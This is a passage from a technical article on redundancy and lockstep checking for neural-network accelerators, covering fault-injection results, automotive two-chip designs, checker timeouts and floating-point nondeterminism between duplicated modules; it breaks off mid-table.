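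The recovery time depends only on the type of layer and the number of input channels. With *k* as the number of groups of 32 input channels, rounded up, the time in clock cycles is

$$R_{1\times1} = 90 + 60\,(k-1) \qquad R_{3\times3} = 330 + 300\,(k-1)$$

for layers with 1×1 and 3×3 filters. With 256 input channels, a retry takes 510 or 2,430 cycles, which is 1.0 or 4.9 microseconds. The size of the picture doesn't matter, because a retry repeats only one tile. In a 1×1 layer with 64 channels, one retry adds 5.9% to the running time for an 8×8 picture and 0.5% for a 28×28 picture.

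Tedeschi and colleagues compared this with a software method that restarts the whole job after an error. The software method lost half its throughput at about 2,000 faults per second, while the hardware method could tolerate a million, far more than a satellite would need. The paper cites an upset rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per memory bit per day in low Earth orbit, and up to 10⁻² in a higher, geostationary orbit during extreme solar events. The 128-kilobyte memory next to the accelerator holds about 1.28 million bits, including check bits. It would have one upset in roughly four years at the first rate and one every seven seconds at the second.

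The more useful benefit is a short delay that the designer can calculate in advance. A restart can add a delay of up to the job's full running time, depending on when the fault occurs, though there is often enough time for that. For a network that finishes in 5 milliseconds, restarting would use very little of the 200 milliseconds assumed in the braking example.

### The fault-injection test

Tedeschi and colleagues tested the design in a gate-level simulation, injecting 100,000 faults in each scenario, one per run. Some faults flipped a stored bit, and others inverted the output of a logic gate for one clock cycle, long enough for a register to capture the wrong value. The workloads were a 1×1 layer and a 3×3 layer, both with 64 input and 64 output channels.

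In redundancy mode, 0.20% to 0.25% of faults led to a wrong result in memory, compared with 6.5% to 7.6% in the unprotected accelerator, a reduction of about 96%. *HMR-NEureka* (Ghionda, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2025) presented the predecessor design, which achieved a 93% reduction with less than 10% more area.

Hangs made up less than 1% of the remaining failures, or one or two runs per scenario. The other failures came from faults in the protection circuits, namely the controller's voters and the error-correction logic. Neither a better comparison between the two halves nor a third copy of the array would have caught them. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest building these few circuits from hardened components.

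The earlier FIT example assumed a raw rate of 500 FIT and a budget of 1 FIT. An accelerator 15% larger would have a raw rate of about 575 FIT, and wrong results in 0.20% to 0.25% of cases would then amount to 1.2 to 1.4 FIT. The design would narrowly miss the budget, entirely because of parts outside the comparison.

Each scenario produced at least 200 wrong results, so sampling error is a minor concern. The choice of faults is a bigger limitation. Each run contained a single transient fault, but a particle can flip several neighbouring bits at once, which the paper notes becomes more common as transistors shrink. No run included an event that disturbs both halves together, so the test doesn't show how much the one-cycle offset helps. The simulated circuit also predates the chip layout, the stage at which engineers normally add the clock-distribution network, where faults could affect both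 halves.

Other choices probably made the results look worse than they would be in practice. Real voltage pulses are usually much shorter than a clock cycle, so many vanish before a register can capture them. The test also counted any wrong value in memory as a failure, although a complete network would mask some of these errors before producing its final answer.

### What a permanent fault does to the retry loop

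Suppose a multiplier in one half has an output bit stuck at 1, and the halves disagree on a tile. Each retry feeds the same inputs to the same broken multiplier and produces the same mismatch.

Safe-NEureka checks the tile again after every retry and starts another retry if the mismatch persists. Tedeschi and colleagues describe no limit on the number of attempts. Without a limit, a persistent mismatch would keep the accelerator from writing the wrong tile to memory but also from finishing the job. Recovery time is therefore predictable only if the fault goes away.

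A watchdog timer, which the paper recommends for hangs in general, would eventually end the loop. But its timeout must be longer than the longest legitimate job, so it may react late. A counter that stops the accelerator after three failed attempts at the same tile would be faster. At 2,430 cycles per attempt, it would trigger within about 15 microseconds. Such a low limit would cause hardly any false alarms, because two transient faults almost never hit the same tile. Even at one fault per second, the chance of another within the next 5 microseconds is about 1 in 200,000.

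The alarm does not indicate which half is defective. Software could identify it by switching to performance mode and running a layer with a known answer. In this mode the halves work on alternate rows of tiles, so the position of the wrong values would show which half is defective. This test is not part of the published design, but it needs no extra hardware.

The system would also need other hardware to run the network on. Safe-NEureka sits next to eight processor cores that can form redundant pairs. Based on the published speed-up, these cores would take about 10.6 milliseconds to run the person detector, twice as long as the accelerator in redundancy mode. Switching to them could keep a satellite's navigation going, but only if someone has written and tested the fallback software beforehand.

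### Faults in the shared weight stream

Unlike a permanent fault inside one half, a fault in the weight stream may not cause a mismatch. Safe-NEureka sends each weight to all processing elements at once, in both modes, because this kept the design simple. The error-correcting code protects the weight in memory and on the way to the accelerator. The streamer then decodes it, and the unprotected value goes to both halves. If a fault changes the weight after decoding but before the path divides, both halves multiply by the same wrong number and produce the same wrong tile. The one-cycle offset doesn't prevent this, since both halves still use the wrong weight in turn.

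The fault-injection test covered this path, because the researchers chose their targets from all gates and registers in the accelerator. The total was low, so single transient faults there contribute little. A permanent fault is more worrying, because a stuck bit at the decoder's output would corrupt weights in every inference without the checker reporting an error. A start-up test with known answers could find it, but only the next time the system starts.

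*RedMulE-FT* (Wiese, Item and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to close this gap. Its accelerator multiplies floating-point matrices and also sends each weight to many processing elements at once. A parity bit travels with each weight and records whether its number of 1s is odd or even, so any single flipped bit makes the two inconsistent. Every processing element checks the parity on arrival, after the path has divided. Separate logic generates the parity bits so that one faulty control signal cannot corrupt both a weight and its parity bit. The check misses two flipped bits in the same weight because they leave the parity unchanged.

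For the other inputs, RedMulE-FT makes neighbouring rows of the array compute the same thing and compares their results before writing them. It duplicates each input before decoding the error-correcting code, so a faulty decoder affects only one of the two rows. It uses two copies of the controller instead of three, and alternate rows receive commands from different copies, so a fault in one copy makes neighbouring rows produce different results.

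Wiese and colleagues injected a million faults into each of three versions of the design:

| | Unprotected | Data path protected | Fully protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra area | none | 2.3% | 25.2% |
| Correct without a retry | 92.92% | 88.01% | 87.45% |
| Correct after a retry | none | 11.35% | 12.55% |
| Wrong result | 6.97% | 0.46% | none seen |
| Hang | 0.11% | 0.19% | none seen |

Protecting the data path removes more than nine-tenths of the wrong results and adds only 2.3% to the area. Removing the remaining errors takes ten times as much additional area, because it requires duplicating the control logic. In a larger array, this duplication would add a smaller percentage, since control logic would make up a smaller share of the chip.

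The table also shows that a sensitive checker triggers many retries for faults that would have done no harm. Only about 7% of faults caused a failure in the unprotected version, but 12.55% triggered a retry in the fully protected one. The extra retries take little time in a design that recovers by itself, but they would cause many unnecessary stops in one that halts a machine at every mismatch.

In the unprotected version, a million faults would include about 70,000 harmful ones. If the protected version caught an equivalent number without a miss, its detection rate would be above 99.99% with 95% confidence, far better than Safe-NEureka's. However, the two tests are not equivalent, because Wiese and colleagues injected faults only into the logic between registers, leaving out the registers themselves and the clock and reset networks. Both tests used single transient faults.

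The two designs also recover differently. On a mismatch, RedMulE-FT stops and interrupts the host processor, which has to restart the whole job. The interrupt signal lasts two cycles so that a brief disturbance on the wire can't erase it. Restarting the job is slower than repeating one tile, but the host's software can easily count failed attempts and give up after a few. Like Safe-NEureka, RedMulE-FT runs at half speed in its redundant mode and can switch the duplicated computation off.

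### Lockstep in automotive accelerators

In cars, permanent faults matter at least as much as particle strikes. ZuSE-KI-Mobil, a German research project, designed its accelerator's redundancy for both. *The ZuSE-KI-Mobil AI Accelerator SoC* (Kempf, Hoefer et al., 2023) describes an array that performs each calculation twice, several clock cycles apart, on different processing elements. A single array acts as both modules in turn, but the fixed delay and hardware comparison are the same as in a tightly coupled pair.

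The rows and columns of the array form neighbouring pairs, and the second calculation swaps the inputs within each pair. Swapping both rows and columns moves each calculation to a processing element fed by a different column wire. If only the rows were swapped, each calculation would move to a different processing element in the same column, and a stuck bit in the wire feeding that column would give both calculations the same wrong input. The accelerator holds the first result and writes it to memory only if the second is identical.

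The second calculation also loads the weights and inputs from memory again. A transient fault on the way from memory would therefore affect only one of the two results, unlike in Safe-NEureka, where both halves share a single read. A wrong value stored in memory would still reach both. Redundancy doubles the memory traffic as well as the computation. To limit this overhead, the software can turn redundancy on only for the layers most sensitive to faults. A mismatch raises an interrupt, and a higher-level controller has to decide what to do. The chip has a pair of lockstep processor cores to coordinate such safety functions. Kempf and colleagues do not report what share of faults the mechanism catches.

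Commercial chips use lockstep more selectively. Texas Instruments' product page for its TDA54 automotive chip lists lockstep for three kinds of processor core but not for its neural processing units. *Why scalable high-performance SoCs are the future of autonomous vehicles* (Schott, 2025), also from Texas Instruments, likewise places lockstep in the application and microcontroller cores. The chip as a whole supports ASIL D functions, so other mechanisms must protect any safety-critical inference. Buyers would need the chip's safety manual to find out which mechanisms these are and how much they cover.

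MIPS offers the ARC NPX6FS family of accelerator designs for other companies' chips, with lockstep for "safety-critical modules". The designs also include safety monitors, watchdog timers, software self-tests and deliberate error injection. MIPS says these features don't significantly affect area. That practically rules out a second copy of the multipliers, so the lockstep probably covers control logic, much like the selective duplication that Tyagi and colleagues recommended for Arm's accelerator. The older, related EV7xFS from Synopsys has an option to set the safety level in software after the chip is made. Synopsys has since sold this processor business to GlobalFoundries.

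A Renesas test chip is the clearest public example of lockstep between complete commercial accelerators. *High Reliable and Performance Deep Learning Accelerator for ADAS and Autonomous Driving* (Matsubara, 2021) describes the chip's three identical accelerators, each with 13,824 multiply-accumulate units and its own 2-megabyte memory. Most of the time, the accelerators separately recognise objects in camera images, which Renesas rates as an ASIL B task. When the chip combines the results from all sensors into a model of the car's surroundings, an ASIL D task, software pairs two of the accelerators in lockstep. While they are paired, the chip's useful peak capacity falls from 66 to 44 trillion operations per second.

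A data-transfer unit copies the same inputs from external memory into both accelerators' local memories, and both accelerators run the same network. The unit then reads and compares the two results and stores the first accelerator's result in external memory. Since each accelerator has its own copy of the data, a bit flip in one local memory should show up in the comparison if it affects the result.

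The transfer unit compares only finished results in memory, so the accelerators don't have to match cycle by cycle. Renesas calls this arrangement lockstep, but it is closer to a loosely coupled pair.

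## Building a loosely coupled pair and choosing between the two

A designer who can't change the chip or access the accelerator's internals can still build a redundant pair from two finished modules, such as two embedded GPU boards, and compare their results. But results no longer arrive in a known clock cycle, so the checker has to match each result to its input, limit how long it waits, and distinguish a slow module from a broken one.

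### From camera frame to comparison

Suppose one camera feeds two modules, A and B, and a small separate processor acts as the checker. Each frame goes through six steps:

1. **Copy and label the input.** A splitter sends the same bytes to both modules, with a frame number, the capture time and a checksum.
2. **Start both inferences.** Each module verifies the checksum and runs the network.
3. **Collect the results.** Each module returns its result with the frame number attached, and the checker files it under that number.
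4. **Wait.** The checker waits until it has both results or until a time limit expires.
5. **Compare.** If the results agree, the checker passes one of them on.
6. **Handle exceptions.** If the results differ or one is missing, the checker withholds the output for that frame and records what went wrong. It discards a late result when it finally arrives.

Without the splitter, each module would fetch its own picture, and the two could end up with slightly different moments of the scene.

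The frame number has to travel through the module with the picture. If B's output program numbered its results by counting them, B could stop computing and keep sending its last answer under new numbers. On an empty road, that answer would match A's, and the checker would not detect that B had stopped.

The time limit should start when the frame is captured. If it started when the first result arrived, it would never begin when both modules hang, for example after a dip in the supply voltage.

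All timestamps should come from one clock. Two ordinary crystal oscillators can differ by 20 parts per million, which adds up to 72 milliseconds after an hour, or more than two frames at 30 frames a second. If the splitter and the checker share a clock, the clocks in the modules don't affect the limit. Modules that timestamp their own results need a protocol such as IEEE 1588 to synchronise their clocks over the network.

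Software that keeps state from earlier frames can make the two modules disagree even when neither has a fault. If A skips a frame that B processes, their object trackers will have different histories and may disagree for many frames. One solution is to compare the modules' detections first and run a single tracker on those that agree. That tracker is outside the sphere of replication, so it needs its own protection, such as a lockstep processor.

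When only one result arrives in time, the checker can use it, but only for a few frames in a row. Doing so for a single frame adds little risk, but without a limit, a fault that stops B would leave A unchecked indefinitely. The checker should also count late results and mismatches separately, because late results typically come from a busy operating system and mismatches from a hardware fault.

### Why healthy modules drift apart

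Two boards with the same hardware and software don't finish at the same moment. The program on each board's main processor submits work to the GPU's driver, and schedulers inside the GPU determine where and when each piece runs. The programmer controls little more than the order of submission. The operating system can also delay the program before it submits the work or after the GPU finishes.

Doran and colleagues tested this in 2021 with two Nvidia Jetson TX1 development boards. Both ran the same object-detection network, SSD MobileNet V2, on 500 pictures from a pedestrian dataset, 100 times each, while a program measured the turnaround time of every inference. They took the usual precautions against delays by tying the program to one processor core and giving it a high real-time priority.

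The boards still had different timing profiles, and each had its own outliers. Doran and colleagues suspected that processor scheduling caused the outliers, because changing the processor's frequency shifted them, but they could not explain why the two profiles differed. The boards' use in earlier projects may partly explain the difference.

For comparison, they ran a version of the same network on an accelerator in a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the designer configures after manufacture. Its timing also had outliers, and they attributed the irregular timing mainly to the operating system. They measured only one such accelerator, so the experiment doesn't show how far two would drift apart.

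Doran and colleagues studied only timing. They did not compare the two boards' outputs or inject any faults, so their results give no estimate of how many errors a loosely coupled pair would catch. They concluded that a GPU pair looked feasible once the outliers were explained and the inputs synchronised, and they expected IEEE 1588 to help. Aligned clocks would let both boards start together, but an operating system could still interrupt one of them partway through.

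Doran and colleagues were also building a tightly coupled pair of accelerators inside one FPGA. Both would receive the same data at the same time and run at the same clock rate, so a checker could compare their bus activity as well as their outputs. They had verified that the standard method for isolating circuits on the FPGA would work, but had not finished the pair. Neither a finished version nor a repeat of the timing test on newer boards seems to have appeared since.

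*Dynamic Lockstep Processors for Applications with Functional Safety Relevance* (2021) describes a related design for ordinary processor cores rather than neural networks. Five cores on an FPGA run independently until one needs to execute safety-critical code. A monitor then interrupts the other cores to find partners for it. A core can join by reading a special memory address, if the monitor accepts it. Once enough cores have joined, the monitor synchronises them and they run the critical code in lockstep. Each core leaves by reading the same address again. Of the monitor's three parts, only the voter is safety-critical. Two accelerators could use a similar handshake to pair up only for critical frames.

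### How long the checker should wait

A short limit causes false alarms, while a long one uses up the fault-tolerant time interval. The following example shows how to choose a limit, using assumed numbers. As in the earlier braking example, the interval is 200 milliseconds, the brakes need 100 milliseconds, and the camera delivers 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour.

Module A usually returns its result 20 milliseconds after capture, with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. Module B is slower, at 22 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 1.5. In one frame out of 10,000, each module also suffers an extra delay, which averages 10 milliseconds and follows an exponential distribution. For a limit *L* well above the usual times, the number of late results per hour is about

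$$108{,}000 \times 10^{-4} \times \left(e^{-(L-20)/10} + e^{-(L-22)/10}\right)$$

The remaining time is calculated for the worst case, in which a fault occurs just too late to affect the current frame. The next frame arrives 33 milliseconds later, and the checker then waits until the limit.

| Limit after capture | Late results per hour | Left of the 200 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | about 2,500 | 42 ms |
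| 30 ms | 9 | 37 ms |
| 40 ms | 3.3 | 27 ms |
| 50 ms | 1.2 | 17 ms |
| 60 ms | 0.44 | 7 ms |
| 70 ms | 0.16 | none |

With a 25-millisecond limit, B's ordinary variation causes almost all the late results. Above 30 milliseconds, the rare extra delays cause nearly all of them, and each further 10 milliseconds of waiting removes only about two-thirds of those that remain. No limit that fits the interval brings the rate much below one late result every two hours, so a car that braked at each one would be unusable.

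The solution is to tolerate one bad frame and raise the alarm only after two in a row. The checker withholds the output of the first bad frame, so a wrong result doesn't reach the brakes, and the car continues on the last agreed result. At 108 km/h, the car travels one metre per frame. With a limit of 30 milliseconds, detection takes up to 97 milliseconds, which leaves 3 milliseconds of the interval. If late frames were independent, two in a row would occur about once in 1,400 hours. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day, that would still mean roughly 700 false alarms a day.

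But late frames are often related. Suppose a delay of 25 milliseconds makes A finish a frame after 45 milliseconds. By then the next frame has waited 12 milliseconds, and A finishes it 32 milliseconds after its capture, which is also late. If the modules process frames strictly in order, about 30% of the late frames in this example make the next one late too. This raises the false-alarm rate from one in 1,400 hours to two or three an hour.

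It helps if a module can abandon an overdue frame and start on the newest one, although GPU software doesn't always allow this. A faster network also helps, because the module can catch up before the next deadline. Either way, the designer needs to measure how often late frames follow each other, which a histogram of turnaround times doesn't show.

The measurement also has to be long. Doran and colleagues ran 50,000 inferences on each board, which would take only 28 minutes at 30 frames a second. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours, an engineer needs to run the pair for about 300 hours without a false alarm, under the same processor load and temperatures as in service.

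### Tesla's two chips

Tesla's 2019 driving computer is a well-documented example of loose coupling in mass production. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, it has two identical chips on one board, each with its own power supply, memory and operating system. All the cameras send images to both chips. Each chip runs the neural networks and plans what the car should do next. The computer compares the two plans, and the car acts only if they agree.

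A safety system with two processor cores in lockstep compares the results, so a small tightly coupled pair checks a large loosely coupled one. The neural-network accelerators run on their own timing. A processor tells an accelerator where to find the image, the weights and the program, and the accelerator raises an interrupt when it finishes.

Comparing the two chips' plans covers far more than the multipliers, since a fault anywhere between the camera input and the finished plan can make the plans differ. But some faults can stay hidden for a long time. If a permanent fault prevents one chip from detecting pedestrians on the left, the plans agree until a pedestrian steps out from that side, which is when the car most needs a valid plan. Comparing the lists of detected objects as well would reveal such a fault earlier if the cameras see pedestrians on the pavement.

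*Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* (Cutress, 2019) records that when someone at the conference asked what happens if the chips disagree, the presenters answered that the frame rate is high and a dropped frame does no harm. Dropping a frame is a reasonable response to a transient fault, but a permanent fault could make the car lose one frame after another.

The separate power supplies help with faults that are easy to locate. Each supply powers one chip and half of the cameras, so if one fails, the car still has a working chip and four cameras with overlapping views.

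Tesla could afford the second chip because it had designed the computer around having two. McLellan (2019), in *HOT CHIPS*, reports that the pair used 72 watts, a quarter more than the previous computer, and cost 20% less. The accelerators used only 15 of those watts.

### Whether Tesla's second chip still duplicates the work

At the same conference, Tesla's presenters said that they had designed the pair primarily for safety, but that the design also let the software team run the chips redundantly or separately. There is a strong incentive to run them separately, because each chip peaks at about 74 trillion operations per second and two chips doing different work offer twice the capacity of two doing the same work.

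By 2022 Tesla appears to have split at least part of the workload between its two chips. 42how's *2022 AI Day* (2022), a translated trade-press report on a Tesla presentation, describes the chips as processing different networks according to task. The networks together had more than a billion parameters and used about 100 trillion operations per second. That total exceeds one chip's capacity, but two copies of a smaller workload could add up to the same number, so the description of the division by task is stronger evidence of a split.

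Tesla again emphasises redundancy in the next generation, AI4. TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 Computer*, a fan site's account of Tesla's statements, says that the two sides run the same tasks and continuously check each other's results, and that either takes over if the other has an error. BASENOR's *Tesla AI4 Chip Explained* traces the redundancy statement to a post by Tesla's AI account on 20 February 2026. Tesla may duplicate the essential driving functions and divide the rest, which would fit both the 2022 description and the later one, but this is a guess. The sources establish that AI4 has two chips and that Tesla presents them as redundant, but not how much of the current driving software runs on both.

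A chip that runs other networks can take over from a crashed chip if it has the necessary software ready, but it can't detect silent corruption in networks it doesn't run itself.

Reports of a third chip are unconfirmed. Electrek's *Tesla quietly starts shipping Model Y with new AI4.5 computer* (2026) reports that owners of new cars found computers labelled "AP45" in January 2026, and that a hacker who studied Tesla's firmware thought they might contain three chips. A third chip would allow a majority vote, but Tesla could equally use it to run larger networks. Electrek (2026) also quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, on an upgrade he announced in April. He gave its memory as 32 gigabytes per chip and 64 in total, which would mean it kept two chips.

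Tesla now seems to have cancelled that upgrade. The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported in December 2026 that Musk had abandoned the AI4.5 chip. 刘 (2026), in *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD*, links the cancelled chip to the April announcement, so the chip is probably not the computer that owners found in January. Musk has said that cars will stay with AI4 while its successor, AI5, goes into Tesla's humanoid robot. The two-chip AI4 computer will therefore probably remain the relevant design for some time.

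### NVIDIA's two-chip platform

NVIDIA sells carmakers a platform called Hyperion, which has two of its Thor chips on one board. The company says the pair provides the computing power and redundancy for Level 4 driving, in which the car drives itself under defined conditions without relying on a human to take over. NVIDIA also offers the pair for robotaxis in *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions*.

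A system with two chips described as redundant could be designed in several ways. Both chips could run the full driving software and compare results, or the second could run a simpler program that only brings the car to a safe stop. The advertised performance isn't enough to determine which design is used. For the older Hyperion 8, NVIDIA quotes a combined figure of about 508 trillion operations per second for two Orin chips, which a carmaker can use in full only if the chips do different work. For Hyperion 10, it quotes up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each Thor chip, and a fully duplicated system would have the useful capacity of one chip.

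According to NVIDIA, Thor supports uses up to ASIL D. As with the Texas Instruments chip, that doesn't establish how well Thor protects a particular network. A carmaker has to check that protection before deciding whether the second chip should compare results, stand by, or do other work.

### Tight and loose coupling compared

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Clock cycles to microseconds after a result is ready | Tens of milliseconds in the camera example |
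| Typical false alarms | Faults that would have done no harm | Late results and small numerical differences |
| Shared parts | Often the clock, power supply, controller or weight stream | Camera, input splitter and checker |
| Off-the-shelf hardware | Only chips with built-in lockstep | Any two sufficiently similar modules |
| Cost | 15% to 100% more area; split arrays also run at half speed | A complete second module with its power and cooling |
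| Recovery from a transient fault | Recompute a tile or a job | Drop the frame and use the next one |
| After a permanent fault | Stop, or switch to other hardware | Continue on the healthy module, if the system can identify it |

A loosely coupled checker that compares only final outputs ignores the harmless intermediate errors that trigger a tightly coupled one, but it must handle timing differences between modules. It may also have to tolerate small numerical differences between healthy modules, depending on how the voter works.

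Safe-NEureka repeats a faulty tile, but a loosely coupled camera system has little reason to recompute an old frame, because a new one showing the current scene arrives within 33 milliseconds. Recovery takes much longer if a module has to restart. The module must boot its operating system, load the network, and then get the current tracking data from the healthy module before the comparison can resume.

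The main advantage of separate modules is that one can keep working after the other has failed. A mismatch between their outputs does not show which module failed, so the system needs other evidence, such as a crash, a missing signal, a memory-error report or a wrong answer to a stored test image. The test image helps mainly with permanent faults, and only those it triggers.

Once the system has identified the healthy module, it can run on that module alone for a short time. In the earlier FIT example, a single accelerator had a harmful fault rate of 35 FIT. If the car needs one minute to reach the hard shoulder, the chance of a harmful fault in that minute is about 6 in 10 billion. Picking the wrong module is far more dangerous than running without a second one for a minute. If the car drove on for weeks without comparison, however, the accelerator would exceed its budget of 1 FIT by a factor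 of 35.

For a team that designs its own accelerator, tight coupling is usually the better choice if the system has to react quickly or if most of its faults are transient, as in a satellite. Tight coupling also suits small control processors in nearly any system, because duplicating them adds little hardware.

A team that buys finished GPU modules can normally compare two separate pieces of hardware only through loose coupling. Running the network twice on one GPU is cheaper, but the two runs share more parts. Doran and colleagues similarly considered GPU modules suited to loose coupling and FPGAs suited to either method.

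A robot in a fenced work area can use a loosely coupled pair if it has enough time to stop. Suppose its fault-tolerant time interval is 500 milliseconds. With the same modules as in the braking example, a limit of 100 milliseconds would produce only about one late result in 120 hours, so the robot could simply stop at every mismatch.

A driverless car can't switch off its computer at motorway speed, so it is better served by two modules with separate power supplies, plus tightly coupled processors that compare the modules' results and control the brakes. If the modules' self-tests can't identify the faulty one reliably enough, the car needs a third module for a majority vote or an independent fallback that can stop it safely.

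## Designing the voter or checker

Suppose two modules run the same person detector for a robot that must stop when someone steps into its path. Module A reports a person and module B doesn't. Whether the robot stops depends on what the checker compares, how much difference it tolerates and which rule it applies when the modules disagree.

### Where to compare

A checker can compare the copies at almost any point between the multipliers and the robot's motors:

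| What the checker compares | When it can report an error | What the comparison requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bus activity | Within a few clock cycles | Copies that run in step |
| Tile or layer outputs | Microseconds to about a millisecond | Access to intermediate results |
| Final scores | After the whole inference | Identical bits or a tolerance |
| Labels and boxes | After the inference and its post-processing | A way to pair up the boxes |
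| Control commands | After planning, often tens of milliseconds | A limit for each command |

A checker that compares the copies later in the computation ignores more harmless errors. Suppose a fault adds 3 to a running sum of 5,000 in one copy. The rounding stage divides the sum by 256 and gets 20 in both copies, so a checker placed after this stage finds no difference. If the fault adds 512, the faulty copy passes on 22, which might lower its final score for the person from 0.91 to 0.90. A comparison of layer outputs would raise an alarm, but a comparison of labels would not, and the robot would stop for the person either way.

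In *An Automotive Case Study on the Limits of Approximation for Object Detection* (2023), Caro, Tabani and colleagues call sporadic misdetections irrelevant because detection software typically averages its confidence over consecutive frames. This is a good reason to compare the modules' outputs late in the pipeline, but only if most faults are transient.

Late comparison takes longer to reveal an error and makes the error's source harder to locate. It can also leave permanent faults hidden, as with Tesla's comparison of plans, whereas comparing layer outputs would often reveal them on the first frame. But late comparison covers more of the system. A checker that compares layer outputs cannot catch an error in the code that later turns scores into boxes.

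Comparing separate modules early also requires them to exchange a lot of data. A single layer with 56×56 positions and 64 channels has about 200,000 outputs, and a network can have dozens of layers. The modules can send a 32-bit checksum for each layer instead. A random corruption leaves the checksum unchanged about once in 4 billion cases. But checksums work only if fault-free modules produce outputs that match bit for bit, since a difference in even the lowest bit of one output changes the checksum.

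The best comparison point depends on how much an alarm disrupts operation. Early comparison suits hardware that recovers within microseconds, such as Safe-NEureka. If every alarm stops a production line, comparing labels and boxes is usually better. The designer can still log layer checksums without raising alarms. If a pair's checksums differ every day while its labels agree, one of the modules probably has a defect that hasn't done any harm yet.

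### Why healthy copies can differ

Two healthy modules may fail a bit-for-bit comparison. Computers round floating-point numbers after every operation, so modules that perform the same operations in different orders can get different results. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. In a different order, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

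A GPU splits a long sum among parallel units and then adds up their partial sums. How it splits the sum depends on the *kernel*, the GPU program that carries out the operation. According to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, a guide to its TensorRT inference software, TensorRT times the available kernels and picks the fastest combination. If two kernels are about equally fast, random timing noise can determine which one it picks. Two separately built versions of the same network, which NVIDIA calls engines, will therefore typically not produce identical bits.

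Getting identical outputs from duplicated modules is harder when they run on different chips. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same kernel search on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. The search chose the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes, and repeating it on a single GPU changed the choice for 1 of the 9. With NVIDIA's matrix library, none of seven test cases gave identical bits on all three GPUs. When two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output values differed, though by no more than about 5 millionths of the output's scale.

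The number of inputs a GPU processes together can also change the order of additions, as *DiFR* (2025) explains for language models. A module that processes images from four cameras at once may therefore produce slightly different outputs from one that processes them one at a time.

Some apparent hardware differences come from differences in the input. Cooper and colleagues found that one language model's prompt template inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the outputs on different GPUs diverged for up to 37.6% of prompts, although they would have matched with a fixed date. In a lockstep pair, the splitter should supply the date, random seeds and anything else that varies, so both modules receive the same values.

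Even tightly coupled processor cores can start in different states. Texas Instruments (2022) warns that a reset does not initialise every register in its lockstep cores. Software has to write the same values to both cores' registers before using them, or the comparator may report an error in healthy hardware.

### How to restore identical results

The easiest remedy is to use two modules of the same type, build the engine once and copy it to both. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?* says that the same engine should give the same result for the same input. A long test run on both modules can confirm this for a particular network. TensorRT can also keep an editable record of its kernel choices, which the developer can use to assign the same kernel to each layer if the engine needs rebuilding.

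Different GPU models need kernels that add in a fixed order if their outputs are to match bit for bit. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix kernels whose order of addition depends only on the shape of the matrices. The kernels avoid the GPU's specialised matrix units, whose internal rounding differs between generations, and use standard arithmetic instructions that give the same bits on every chip. With these kernels, all seven test cases matched exactly on all three GPUs. The method covers only a network's linear layers, so other operations, such as attention, could still differ.

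Fixed-order kernels can be slow. *LLM-42* (2026) measured 194 trillion operations per second for a kernel whose results don't depend on batch size, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's standard library, a loss of 63%. Cooper and colleagues cite a loss of about 20% for similar kernels from the company Thinking Machines Lab, so the loss depends heavily on the implementation. Cooper and colleagues' own kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method for reducing differences between GPUs, but that method was slower than ordinary inference.

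Integer arithmetic avoids the problem in the sums, because adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of 131,071 such products, far more than most layers need. But the hardware must keep the full sum. Chen (2026) points out in *The Integer Alibi* that on some older processors, 8-bit routines add pairs of products in a 16-bit register that clips large values.

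Differences can still arise after the sum, when software multiplies it by floating-point scale factors and rounds the result. Chen swapped one 8-bit matrix kernel for another on the same GPU. Each kernel reproduced its own results exactly after a restart, but in the largest run the two produced different text for all 64 prompts. When Chen gave both kernels the same inputs layer by layer, their outputs never differed by more than one step of the 16-bit output format.

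To confirm the cause, Chen rounded the weights' scale factors to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so it normally adds no rounding error. The two kernels then agreed exactly in all 196 layers of one model and all 252 of another, and on every generated text in the two end-to-end tests. Rounding the scale factors also changes the network, so Chen does not present it as a ready-made fix. An accelerator that rescales its sums using only integer operations does not have these differences, so its checker can require identical bits.

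### Setting a tolerance

Requiring bit-identical outputs may be impractical if the copies use different chips or software. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) argues that neural networks generally don't need them, because what matters is whether the system detects and classifies an object properly. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* likewise proposes judging results by their meaning, for example by whether the confidence exceeds a threshold.

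For numbers, a common test accepts two values *a* and *b* if

$$|a - b| \le t_{\text{abs}} + t_{\text{rel}}\,|b|$$

The absolute tolerance matters for values near zero and the relative tolerance for large ones. With both set to 0.01, values near 0 may differ by 0.01 and values near 100 by about 1. The formula treats *b* as the reference, so swapping the two values can change the result. For example, 100 and 101.015 pass if *b* is the larger value and fail if it is the smaller. A checker for two copies of equal standing should use the larger of |*a*| and |*b*| in place of |*b*|.

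The checker also has to handle "not a number" (NaN), the special value that a computer returns for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a checker that raises an alarm when the difference is *greater* than the tolerance will not raise one if one copy returns NaN. The checker should instead accept the results only if the difference is within the tolerance.

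A wider tolerance causes fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose the person scores of two healthy modules differ by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.002, at 108,000 frames an hour. Suppose also that faults shift a score by anything from 0.0001 to 1, with each factor of ten equally likely:

| Tolerance | False alarms per hour | Faulty shifts missed |
|---|---|---|
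| 0.006 | 290 | 44% |
| 0.008 | 7 | 48% |
| 0.010 | 0.06 | 50% |
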